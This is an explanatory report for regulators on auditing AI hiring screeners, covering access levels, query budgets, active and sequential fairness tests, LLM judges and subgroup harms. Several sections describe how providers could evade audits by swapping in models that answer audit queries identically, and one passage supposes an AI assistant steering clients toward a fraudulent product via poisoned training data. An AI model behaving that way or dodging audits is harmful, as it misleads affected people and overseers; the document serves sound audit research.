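# Auditing High-Dimensional and Geographically Distributed Algorithmic Systems for Regulators

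## What a regulator's audit must establish

In an algorithmic audit, someone independent of a computer system's makers assesses the system against stated criteria and reports a result that others can act on. These systems include software that sorts job applications, approves loans or flags benefit claims as possible fraud. Many now run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Before such software existed, social scientists tested for discrimination by sending two people who differed only in, say, ethnicity to the same landlord and recording over many visits whether they were treated differently. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, credits Sandvig and colleagues with proposing in 2014 to test algorithms in a similar way.

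Regulators, the public authorities that enforce the law on algorithmic systems, now rely on audits, and in some places the law requires them. Current systems are hard to audit because they are high-dimensional and distributed. A system is high-dimensional when it has so many input features, possible outputs or internal parameters that nobody can check the combinations one by one. It is distributed when many parties, or parties in many places, train, host, supply or use it.

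### Audits and accountability

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Assessors count as independent if they work separately from the engineers, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify. The definition excludes experiments on a toy model that represents no real product, because they have no identified target. It also excludes research that measures bias in the abstract without aiming to hold anyone accountable for it.

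Sources differ on who counts as an auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the convention used in other industries. A first-party audit is a company's audit of its own products, a second-party audit comes from a contractual partner or a firm the partner hires, and a third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body, usually working to fixed standards. Under that convention, journalists and academics who expose a faulty system are not auditors. Birhane and colleagues do count them, but they class any firm that the audited company pays as an "internal" auditor, even when a statute calls it independent. The broader definition suits a regulator better, since useful evidence may come from its own staff, a hired firm, a university or a civil-society group. But the contract still matters. A hired firm depends on the client for its fee, though it gets access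 to information that outsiders, who have no client, struggle to obtain.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, publishing information is not enough, because it need not lead any particular forum to scrutinise it. The consequences need not be fines or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman who can only make recommendations still counts as a forum if a parliament can act on them. An auditor with no legal powers could therefore qualify too, provided a regulator with powers reads the audit. A model can't pay a fine or change its own policy, so in Kun's adaptation to AI the forum questions a responsible party about the model.

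Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates for other firms. Wilson and colleagues conducted the audit in 2020, working with the company's staff and code. They checked, among other things, whether pymetrics had correctly implemented its own fairness test and whether demographic data had leaked into training. They also gave the company 30 days to fix any problem before they published. Pymetrics passed, with qualifications. By Bovens's standard, the audit is a fairly weak example of accountability, because the only sanction was publicity and, as Kun notes, the process skipped the stage of debate between the two sides.

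Many audits make a weak case. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability their authors wanted. A badly designed audit can also do harm by lending credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, uses the established term "audit washing" for this.

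### A screening model in three countries

Suppose a company, the provider, trains a language model to screen job applications and sells it to employers in the United States, Germany and India. The auditor examines the provider's system. Three hosting companies run the model on their own servers, and each offers an endpoint, which is an address where the model answers queries. A query is one input that somebody sends to record the answer. When an applicant uploads a résumé, the employer's software sends it with the job description to one of the endpoints. The model returns a decision to advance or reject the applicant, with a few sentences of justification.

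Godinot's doctoral thesis *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* distinguishes active users, who send requests to a model, from passive users, who are affected by its outputs. In hiring, the employer is the active user and the applicant is the passive one. The applicant may not know that the model exists, which limits how far a regulator can rely on complaints.

What an auditor can find out about this model depends first on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

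- Black-box access is the ability to send queries and see answers, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind each answer.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, the company's own test results.

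"Inside access" is a convenient name for everything beyond the first kind, including logs and interviews with staff. The finer labels are unreliable. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the deploying firm's logs and prompts but can't see the model's internals, which is nearly the reverse of what Casper and colleagues mean by it. Godinot avoids these labels by listing separately which object the auditor can access and how. An auditor who receives a random sample of last year's decisions has the same kind of object as one who can submit any résumé, but can't run the same tests. A regulator drafting a demand for access would do well to specify both the object and the means of access.

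Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the auditor cannot examine components separately. Both positions can be right, since the minimum access for an audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

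### Where the difficulty enters

"High-dimensional" and "distributed" each cover several different things, and these get in the way at different steps of an audit.

| Sense | In the screening example | Step it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Many input features | Every fact and phrase in a résumé | Sampling behaviour |
| Open-ended outputs | The written justification | Scoring answers, and comparing them across endpoints |
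| Many parameters | Billions of weights | Learning anything from inside access |
| Many combinations of attributes | Women over 50 in one region | Searching subgroups |
| Many places of use | Three countries with different laws and groups | Covering places |
| Many endpoints | Three hosts, each able to change what it runs | Confirming which model is running, and that auditors and users get the same answers |
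| Many training sites | Data centres in several countries | Proving how the model was trained |
| Many data holders | Employers who each keep their own applicants' records | Pooling measurements, and inside access |
| Many suppliers | A base model from another company underneath | Tracing who is responsible |

If a résumé consisted of just 30 yes-or-no facts, there would be $2^{30}$ possible résumés, about 1.07 billion, and an auditor sending one query per second would need 34 years to try them all. Real résumés are free text, so there are far more possibilities. The auditor therefore has to choose which ones to test, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that, with black-box access, results are sensitive to the techniques the evaluator picks.

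The number of attribute combinations grows more slowly, but an audit runs out of data for them sooner. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups, ten regions and disability status (yes or no) give 1,200 subgroups. An audit set, meaning the queries on which an audit bases its conclusion, might contain 6,000 résumés. That leaves five per subgroup, too few to conclude much about any of them.

### The demographic parity gap

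A common way to express unequal treatment as a number is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In Godinot's notation, $h$ is the model, $X$ an application, $G$ the applicant's group, and $h(X)=1$ means that the model advances the applicant:

$$\text{gap} = P(h(X)=1 \mid G=1) - P(h(X)=1 \mid G=0)$$

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the German employers, and the model advances 300 of the men and 250 of the women. The rates are 30% and 25%, a gap of 5 percentage points. The tolerance is the largest gap in either direction that the audit's criteria allow. If it is 3 points, the model fails.

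The model would pass under the four-fifths rule in US guidelines on employee selection, which flags a group whose rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here 25/30 is 0.83, so the rule flags nothing. At a more selective employer, where the model advances 6% of men and 4% of women, the 2-point gap is within tolerance, but the ratio is 0.67, so the four-fifths rule flags it. Neither rule is always stricter, so an auditor has to state the criterion before measuring.

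*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured gaps of this kind in fourteen language models. The researchers built pairs of candidate profiles identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, matched them to about 6,000 real US job postings, and asked each model for a yes or no on each candidate. Of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, answered yes only to the White-named candidate in 953 and only to the Black-named one in 443, and gave both the same answer in the rest. The gap is $(953-443)/24{,}024$, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Because each pair has the same qualifications, these figures isolate the effect of the name. They don't give the gap among an employer's real applicants, which also depends on who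 applies and what their records are.

The gap does not measure whether a screener selects qualified applicants. A screener that tossed a coin for every applicant would have an expected gap of zero but would be useless. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the better candidate, using generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate plainly had more of the qualifications in the job description. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models in the test, picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, and many models did worse. When the two candidates were equally qualified, models often chose one even when they could decline to.

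A gap can also appear without any error. If 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women meet the job's requirements, an error-free screener will show a gap of 10 points. Closing that gap would require rejecting qualified men or advancing unqualified women. Godinot lists another metric, equalized odds, which compares the groups' rates only among applicants with the same true outcome. On that metric, the error-free screener has a gap of zero. When the groups' qualification rates differ, no screener can have a zero gap on both metrics unless it ignores qualifications. Calculation alone can't determine which metric should take priority, especially when the requirements themselves may be unfair.

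Other harms have nothing to do with differences between groups. The screening model might leak applicants' personal data, or invent a criminal record in its written justification, at the same rate for every group. Raji and colleagues report that critics faulted HireVue, a hiring-software company, for a focus on fairness that drew attention away from harder questions such as privacy and whether the product works.

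### From a number to a decision

Suppose an auditor reports the 5-point gap to the German regulator. Before issuing an order, the regulator needs support for four further claims: that the measured behaviour is typical, that it covers the people affected, that it belongs to the deployed model, and that a responsible party can be named. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true. The gap is an evaluation result. Showing that the behaviour belongs to the deployed model requires verification, which better statistics on the same answers won't provide.

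An audit can easily miss a system's typical behaviour, because the test itself can create the effect it measures. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which language models judged pairs of résumés. The usual format, which forces the model to pick one of the two, produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The ratio came from the format and the order of the résumés, not from genuine bias. If the employers' software sends applications one at a time, as in the running example, the regulator learns little about what happens to applicants from a forced choice between two candidates. Godinot raises the deeper problem that the definition of the gap assumes a known distribution of users, which neither the auditor nor the provider has.

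The people affected differ from country to country. Gao and colleagues' lists of names would be of little use in India, where an auditor has to examine caste and region. The evidence there is thinner and conflicting. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study that found dominant-caste names were shortlisted more often, and another that swapped names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. So a finding of no bias in the United States is not evidence about applicants in India. Pooling results across countries can also mislead, because a 5-point gap favouring men in one country and an equal gap favouring women in another average to zero if both countries have the same number of applicants.

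An audit must establish which model is deployed. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 3.01 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but an insignificant 0.16 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a model from the same family released months apart. If a host swapped one for the other, the audit's figure would immediately be wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that even without a swap, findings can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

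Naming a responsible party is hard because different parties hold different parts of the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs but can't inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so its conclusion is the least certain of the three.

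Courts already face a version of this problem in hiring. Workday, a California company, supplies screening software to other employers. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that it must face claims that the software unlawfully screened out those employers' applicants. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called that argument "odd" and said its logic would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world. The German regulator has the same problem as an enforcer, and must decide whether to pursue the employer that rejected the applicants, the host whose endpoint answered, or a provider that may have no office in Germany.

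## Estimating a model's behaviour from a limited number of queries

The 5-point gap in the German example came from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If nobody else applied, the gap is exact for that group. But the regulator also needs to know how the model treats applicants in general, including next month's, and these 2,000 people are only a sample of them. Another 2,000 would have produced a somewhat different gap.

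### How many queries an average needs

Suppose the auditor draws $n$ résumés at random from each group and sends each one to the model once. If the model advances a fraction $p$ of a group, a single yes-or-no answer has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add. The standard error of the gap is

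$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured gap lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. That distance is the margin, $m$. The product $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when the rate is one half, so rates near one half are the hardest case. Putting 0.25 in for both groups and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{m^2} = \frac{1.9208}{m^2}$$

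A margin of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, therefore requires about 768 queries per group. A margin of 0.01 requires about 19,200, because a margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many queries.

The formula doesn't depend on how long a résumé is, how many features it has or how many weights the model has. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand people gives about as good an estimate in India as in Belgium. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses random sampling as its baseline and justifies it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any rates and any sample size. For 95% confidence, the inequality gives $\ln(40)/m^2$ queries per group, or about 1,476 at a margin of 0.05. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the normal approximation therefore needs nearly twice as many queries.

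The calculation assumes that the auditor can draw résumés at random from the population of interest, that the model answers the auditor as it answers employers, and that the model stays the same throughout the audit. Either of the last two assumptions can fail. Randomness in the answers is less of a problem. A language model may advance a résumé on one try and reject it on the next, but the term $p(1-p)$ already includes that variation if each query uses a newly drawn résumé. Sending the same résumé twenty times would mostly measure how the model treats that résumé.

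With rates of 30% and 25% and 1,000 applicants per group, the German margin of error is 3.9 points, so the true gap plausibly lies between 1.1 and 8.9 points. The sample is good evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't show that the gap exceeds the 3-point tolerance. If the true gap is 5 points, the auditor needs about 7,800 applicants per group for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 3. It is much better to do this calculation before the audit.

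Matched pairs can reduce the number of queries needed. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both résumés in most name-swapped pairs, so the margin of error on the 2.12-point gap is only about 0.3 points, treating the pairs as independent. With the same number of unmatched résumés per group and rates near one half, it would have been about 0.9 points. This reduction applies only to measuring the effect of the name.

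### What random sampling misses

The number of input features matters when an auditor wants to know how a model behaves on every input rather than on average. If a résumé contained thirty facts and each could take ten values, there would be $10^{30}$ possible résumés, and an auditor could test only a tiny fraction of them.

Suppose instead that the auditor sends $n$ random queries and sees no failures, where a failure might be an invented criminal record. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

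$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model answers a thousand queries without a failure, the auditor can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A model that handles a million applications a year could still fail on up to 3,000 of them. To lower that bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million queries without a failure.

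| Queries per group | Margin on the gap, rates near one half | Upper bound on the group's failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 5 points | 0.39% |
| 4,802 | 2 points | 0.062% |
| 19,208 | 1 point | 0.016% |

An audit large enough to measure a gap can still be far too small to find a rare fault. Suppose the model rejects anyone whose résumé contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one application in 100,000. An audit of 1,536 résumés, enough for a 5-point margin, has about a 1.5% chance of including the phrase. The fault also barely changes the average, so the measured gap does not reveal it.

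The worst case is even harder to estimate than the failure rate, because a bound on the rate doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. A single untested input among $10^{30}$ could produce any output. To rule out a severe failure, an auditor has to assume something about how the model behaves between the tested inputs or inspect its internals. An auditor can also design queries to provoke failures, and one success proves that the failure exists. But if 40 of 200 such queries produce failures, 20% is not the failure rate among applicants, because the auditor chose queries that were likely to fail. Failure rates are also harder to estimate for combinations of attributes, because each subgroup gets only a small share of the queries.

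### Choosing queries instead of drawing them at random

An auditor who knows what kind of rule produced a model's answers can sometimes use far fewer queries than random sampling, which ignores any pattern in the answers. For example, if a screener advances everyone above some cut-off on a 1,000-point test, the auditor can ask about a score of 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining range. Ten queries locate the cut-off. The auditor can then use the two groups' score distributions to calculate the gap between their rates of advancing, without further queries.

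In active auditing, each answer helps determine the next query. Yan and Zhang's auditor knows the distribution of applicants and the hypothesis class, the family of models to which the provider's model belongs, such as all linear scoring rules. After each answer, the auditor discards every model in the family that would have answered differently, and the remaining models form the version space. The auditor stops when the largest and smallest gaps among these models differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and reports their midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of every remaining model's gap.

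Yan and Zhang set a stronger aim than estimating one model's gap in acceptance rates between two groups. They want the estimate to be accurate for every model consistent with the answers, because a provider could pass the audit and then switch to another model that answers the audit's queries the same way. They call an audit that still holds after such a switch manipulation-proof. In one of their examples, the model rejects everyone in one group, while the other group has $2n$ possible applicants on whom the model family allows any pattern of decisions. A random sample of $n$ applicants from the second group gives a good estimate of its acceptance rate. However, the provider could then switch to a model that agrees on those $n$ applicants but differs on the untested half, moving the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

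In principle, the auditor should always send the query whose less helpful answer leaves the least work to do. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case, but also that even approximating the number of queries required is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their practical algorithm works differently:

1. A learning program proposes a candidate model.
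2. The algorithm looks for two models in the family that agree with the candidate on all queries chosen so far but have very different gaps. It adds queries on which at least one of the two disagrees with the candidate, and repeats this until no such pair remains.
3. The auditor sends the chosen queries to the real model. If the answers match the candidate's, the audit is finished. If they don't, the mismatch goes back to the learning program, which proposes a new candidate.

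Yan and Zhang tested this on logistic regression, a simple linear model, using student records and COMPAS, a dataset about predictions of reoffending. Both datasets were small. With budgets of 20 to 120 queries, their algorithm left the narrowest range of possible gaps every time. On estimation error, the two active methods they tried generally beat random sampling, but neither was consistently the best.

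### Why flexible models remove the advantage

The halving trick works because a cut-off rule is rigid, so one answer settles many others. A family of models is less rigid when it has more capacity, meaning the ability to fit arbitrary answers. One standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Cut-off rules on one test score have VC dimension 1, because they can accept or reject any single score but can't accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher. Linear rules on 30 features have VC dimension 31.

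Yan and Zhang show that a model family's capacity limits how few queries an auditor can use, even for plain estimation. If the family has VC dimension $d$ of at least 1,600 and the target error $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/40, then for any auditing method that makes fewer than on the order of $\min(d, 1/\varepsilon^2)$ queries, there is some population and some model in the family for which the method misses the true gap by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability above 1/8. For linear rules and normally distributed features, they also give a method that needs only about $\min(d, 1/\varepsilon^2)$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is now the number of features. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, so this method needs far fewer queries than random sampling when a linear rule has 30 features, but no fewer when it has 10,000. Higher dimension doesn't increase the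 number of queries random sampling needs, but it rules out methods that need fewer.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a blunter result about manipulation-proofness. Suppose the family can fit any labelling of the inputs whatsoever, and the audit set covers a share $s_1$ of one group's possible applicants and $s_0$ of the other's. At one extreme, a consistent model accepts every untested member of the first group and rejects every untested member of the second. At the other extreme, it does the reverse. The distance between the two resulting gaps is

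$$(1-s_1)+(1-s_0) = 2 - s_1 - s_0$$

The formula depends only on the share of each group tested, so a chosen audit set cannot narrow the range more than a random one with the same shares. Testing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, compared with a maximum of 2 (from $-1$ to $+1$). With $10^{30}$ possible résumés, any feasible audit leaves almost the whole range possible.

Real models can't fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues weaken the assumption in two ways. They show that the conclusion still holds, up to an error term, for models that can fit any audit set of reasonable size and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models do. They also analyse a toy model that memorises the decisions for some applicants and rejects everyone else. In a simulation with 1,000 possible applicants and 100 audit queries, the best choice of queries did no better than a random choice once the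 model could memorise more than 70% of the applicants.

The researchers then trained ordinary models on three datasets: student records (395 rows), COMPAS (6,172) and census incomes (22,268). They used linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, in a total of 500 settings. For each setting, they drew random audit sets of 10% of the rows and measured the range of gaps that remained possible. They measured each model family's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. The range grew with capacity on all three datasets and came close to the maximum of 2 on the student and census data.

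The most accurate settings had fairly low capacity on the two larger datasets and left a range near zero, so a provider who only wants an accurate model may end up with one that is easy to audit. But a provider who wants to frustrate the auditor can choose the most flexible setting, which in most cases lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the small student dataset.

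The 768-query estimate still holds, because a random sample measures the gap of the model that gave the answers. But if the model family is very flexible, no sample of realistic size can constrain the other models that would have given the same answers. All the experiments used small tables and fairly simple models, so how far the results apply to language models is a guess. It seems clear enough that language models would be harder to constrain, since they are far more flexible. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the family is in the same position as one who faces a family that can fit anything. For the screening model, then, a large random sample is the sensible default, and elaborate selection of queries probably isn't worth the effort. Godinot and colleagues also conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

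Another objection is that the guarantee may be too restrictive. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that Yan and Zhang's method needs about as many answers as reconstructing the model would. A provider that has to preserve all those answers can hardly change the model, even for good reasons.

Later in 2026, Ajarra and Basu's *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* proposed a method that avoids reconstructing the model. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only which of them, if either, the model favours. From these comparisons, the auditor learns a rule that predicts which group the model favours for which inputs. The auditor requests a new comparison only when the rules consistent with earlier results disagree about its outcome.

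On COMPAS, with two groups and linear models, the new method's estimation error was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference doesn't matter in practice to a regulator with a 3-point tolerance. Confidentiality may be the more useful gain, because the provider reveals fewer individual decisions that somebody could use to copy the model. The new method still has the capacity problem. Its query bound depends on a measure of how many comparisons a family of rules can isolate one at a time, and when that measure is infinite, the method has no advantage over random sampling.

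### Stopping early

A fixed sample size is wasteful if the model turns out to be badly biased, since a few hundred queries might have been enough. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they become significant would save queries, but each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fresh batch every month at the 5% level has a $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%, chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model is fair.

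Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows the auditor to look after every answer. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round the auditor draws one applicant from each group, and the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_1 - Y_0)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the model advances the applicant and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the answers. At a stake of 0.25, wealth grows by a quarter when the model advances only the man, shrinks by a quarter when it advances only the woman, and otherwise stays put. If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. So the auditor can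 raise the alarm at 20, at any time, and keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

To test against a tolerance instead of zero, the gambler subtracts the tolerance from each difference and plays two games, one for each direction of bias. The alarm threshold for each game doubles to 40. Suppose the tolerance is 3 percentage points and the gambler knows the best stake in advance. If the model advances 30% of men and 25% of women, raising the alarm takes about 7,300 pairs on average, only slightly fewer than the 7,800 per group that a fixed sample needs. If the model advances 40% of men and 25% of women, it takes about 225 pairs. In practice, the gambler has to learn the best stake during the test and needs somewhat more pairs. The expected number of pairs grows roughly with $1/(\Delta-\varepsilon)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, so a gap just above the tolerance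 takes very long to detect.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repeated looks, the conventional tests produced far too many false alarms, and the corrected versions were usually slower than the betting test. If the betting test raises no alarm before the budget runs out, however, the auditor has not shown that the model is within tolerance. To show that, the auditor needs a reverse test, starting from the assumption that the gap is too large and looking for evidence against it.

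An auditor who watches several streams of answers at once, such as one per country and endpoint, is more likely to get a false alarm. The standard correction multiplies the threshold by the number of streams. With nine streams it rises from 20 to 180, and since wealth grows exponentially, reaching it takes about 1.7 times as long. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, show that combining evidence across streams can detect a problem much faster. If many streams show a problem, multiplying the gamblers' wealth together raises the alarm sooner as the number of streams grows. If only one or two do, the fair streams can shrink the product, so the paper proposes a combined test that does about as well as the standard correction in that case. An alarm from a combined test means that something is wrong in at least one stream, but the auditor still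 has to find out which.

### When the queries don't resemble the applicants

All these calculations describe the population from which the auditor drew the queries. Suppose the gap is 10 points among recent graduates and 1 point among everyone else, and that graduates make up 20% of real applicants but half of the audit set, perhaps because their résumés were easier to collect. The audit set gives a gap of 5.5 points, well over the tolerance. If both sexes have the same mix of graduates and others, the gap among real applicants is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1$, or 2.8 points, just under the tolerance.

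Auditors usually correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting each answer by how common that kind of applicant is in reality, divided by how often they sampled it. Here graduates are 20% of applicants but half the sample, so they get a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and everyone else gets 1.6. Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their betting test, and its false-alarm guarantee still holds, even if the sampling scheme changes during the audit. But weighting reduces precision. With these weights, 1,000 queries are as informative as roughly 735 representative ones, and more extreme weights reduce precision much further.

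Weighting can't help with applicants whom the auditor never samples. It also requires knowledge of the real population, which the auditor may not have. Chugg and colleagues allow for estimated population figures if the auditor can bound the error in them, though wider bounds slow the test down. With free text, an auditor can usually weight only on a few known characteristics, such as age, region and occupation. If the auditor generated the résumés with a language model, matching them to real applicants on those characteristics won't make them read like real résumés, and a screening model may well respond to the difference.

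### Scoring written answers

Bad justifications are harder for software to count than decisions to advance or reject an applicant, because someone has to read each justification and decide whether, for example, it invents a fact about the applicant. People can do this for a few hundred answers. For tens of thousands, the practical option is to use another language model as the judge, although it will also make mistakes.

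Suppose the judge flags 90% of justifications that contain an invented fact (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of those that don't (its specificity). If 2% of justifications contain an invented fact, the judge flags $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05$, or 6.7% of them. The reported failure rate is more than three times the true one, and most of the flags are false. More queries would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

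*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge flags, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this gives $0.017/0.85$, or 2%, as it should. The auditor has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have also scored.

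For rare failures, the set of human-scored justifications has to be large. If people find 100 justifications clean and the judge passes 95 of them, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.99. With those two values, the formula gives corrected failure rates ranging from below zero to 6.4%. Narrowing the margin of error on specificity to half a percentage point would take about 7,300 clean justifications scored by people, which removes much of the reason for using a judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the calibration set is small. It also finds that diagnostics can reveal an unreliable comparison but can't fully repair one when the judge is poor. One likely reason is that the formula's denominator approaches zero as the judge gets closer to guessing, which magnifies small calibration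 errors.

Scoring errors can hide a gap between groups or create a false one. If the judge is equally accurate for both groups, it shrinks the gap by the factor $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, so a true 5-point difference in invented facts is measured as 4.25 points. If the true failure rate is 2% for both men and women, but the judge's specificity is 95% on men's applications and 92% on women's, the scores will show a false difference of 2.9 points, almost the entire tolerance. The auditor therefore needs to calibrate the judge separately for each group. Missed failures also raise the limit given by the 3/n rule. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, 1,000 answers without a flag limit the failure rate to 0.5%, not 0.3%.

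Human scores are not a perfect reference either, and the rate at which raters agree can overstate their reliability. Two people who each flagged 2% of the answers at random would agree on 96% of them, almost entirely because both passed nearly everything. For rare failures, a more informative measure is how often the second rater flags an answer that the first one flagged, which is only 2% of the time in this example.

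## Finding harm in subgroups when there are too many to check

A model can treat men and women equally, and younger and older applicants equally, while rejecting far too many older women. Suppose 2,000 people apply to one of the US employers and the model advances 600 of them:

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 225 of 800 (28.1%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
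| Women | 285 of 900 (31.7%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Both sexes | 510 of 1,700 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |

The model advances 15% of women aged 50 and over, compared with 30.8% of everyone else, but separate audits by sex and by age each find a gap of exactly zero.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern fairness gerrymandering and points out that it can arise by accident. In the paper's example, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women, so it accepts half of each sex and half of each race.

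The problem is older than machine learning. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the carmaker over its seniority system. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

### Counting the subgroups

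The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. For each yes/no attribute, a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute. So $d$ attributes give $3^d$ definitions, including the one that ignores every attribute and covers the whole population. Ten attributes give 59,049 definitions, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Some papers count only the finest subgroups, which specify a value for every attribute. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) counts $2^q$ subgroups for $q$ binary attributes, or 1,024 for ten. The 1,200 subgroups in the earlier example of sex, age, ethnicity, region and disability were also the finest ones. Also counting subgroups that leave out one or more attributes raises that number to $3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 11 \times 3$, or 4,158.

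A computer can check 59,049 groups in seconds. Even with twenty attributes, an auditor can skip most combinations, because if a group has too few people to judge, so does every narrower group within it. Checking every group becomes infeasible when there are many more attributes, or when the attributes are continuous, like income, and a subgroup can be anyone whose weighted score exceeds some cut-off.

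### Searching for the worst-treated group

Kearns and colleagues measure a subgroup's unfairness as its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. In the table, women aged 50 and over are 5% of applicants, and their rate is 15 points below the overall 30%, which gives an unfairness of 0.0075. Weighting by size keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the search. But it can also let a model pass despite serious harm to a small group. If the limit were 0.03, the model could reject all of these women and still pass, because their unfairness would be only 0.015. A regulator who uses this measure needs a much lower limit than the ordinary tolerance.

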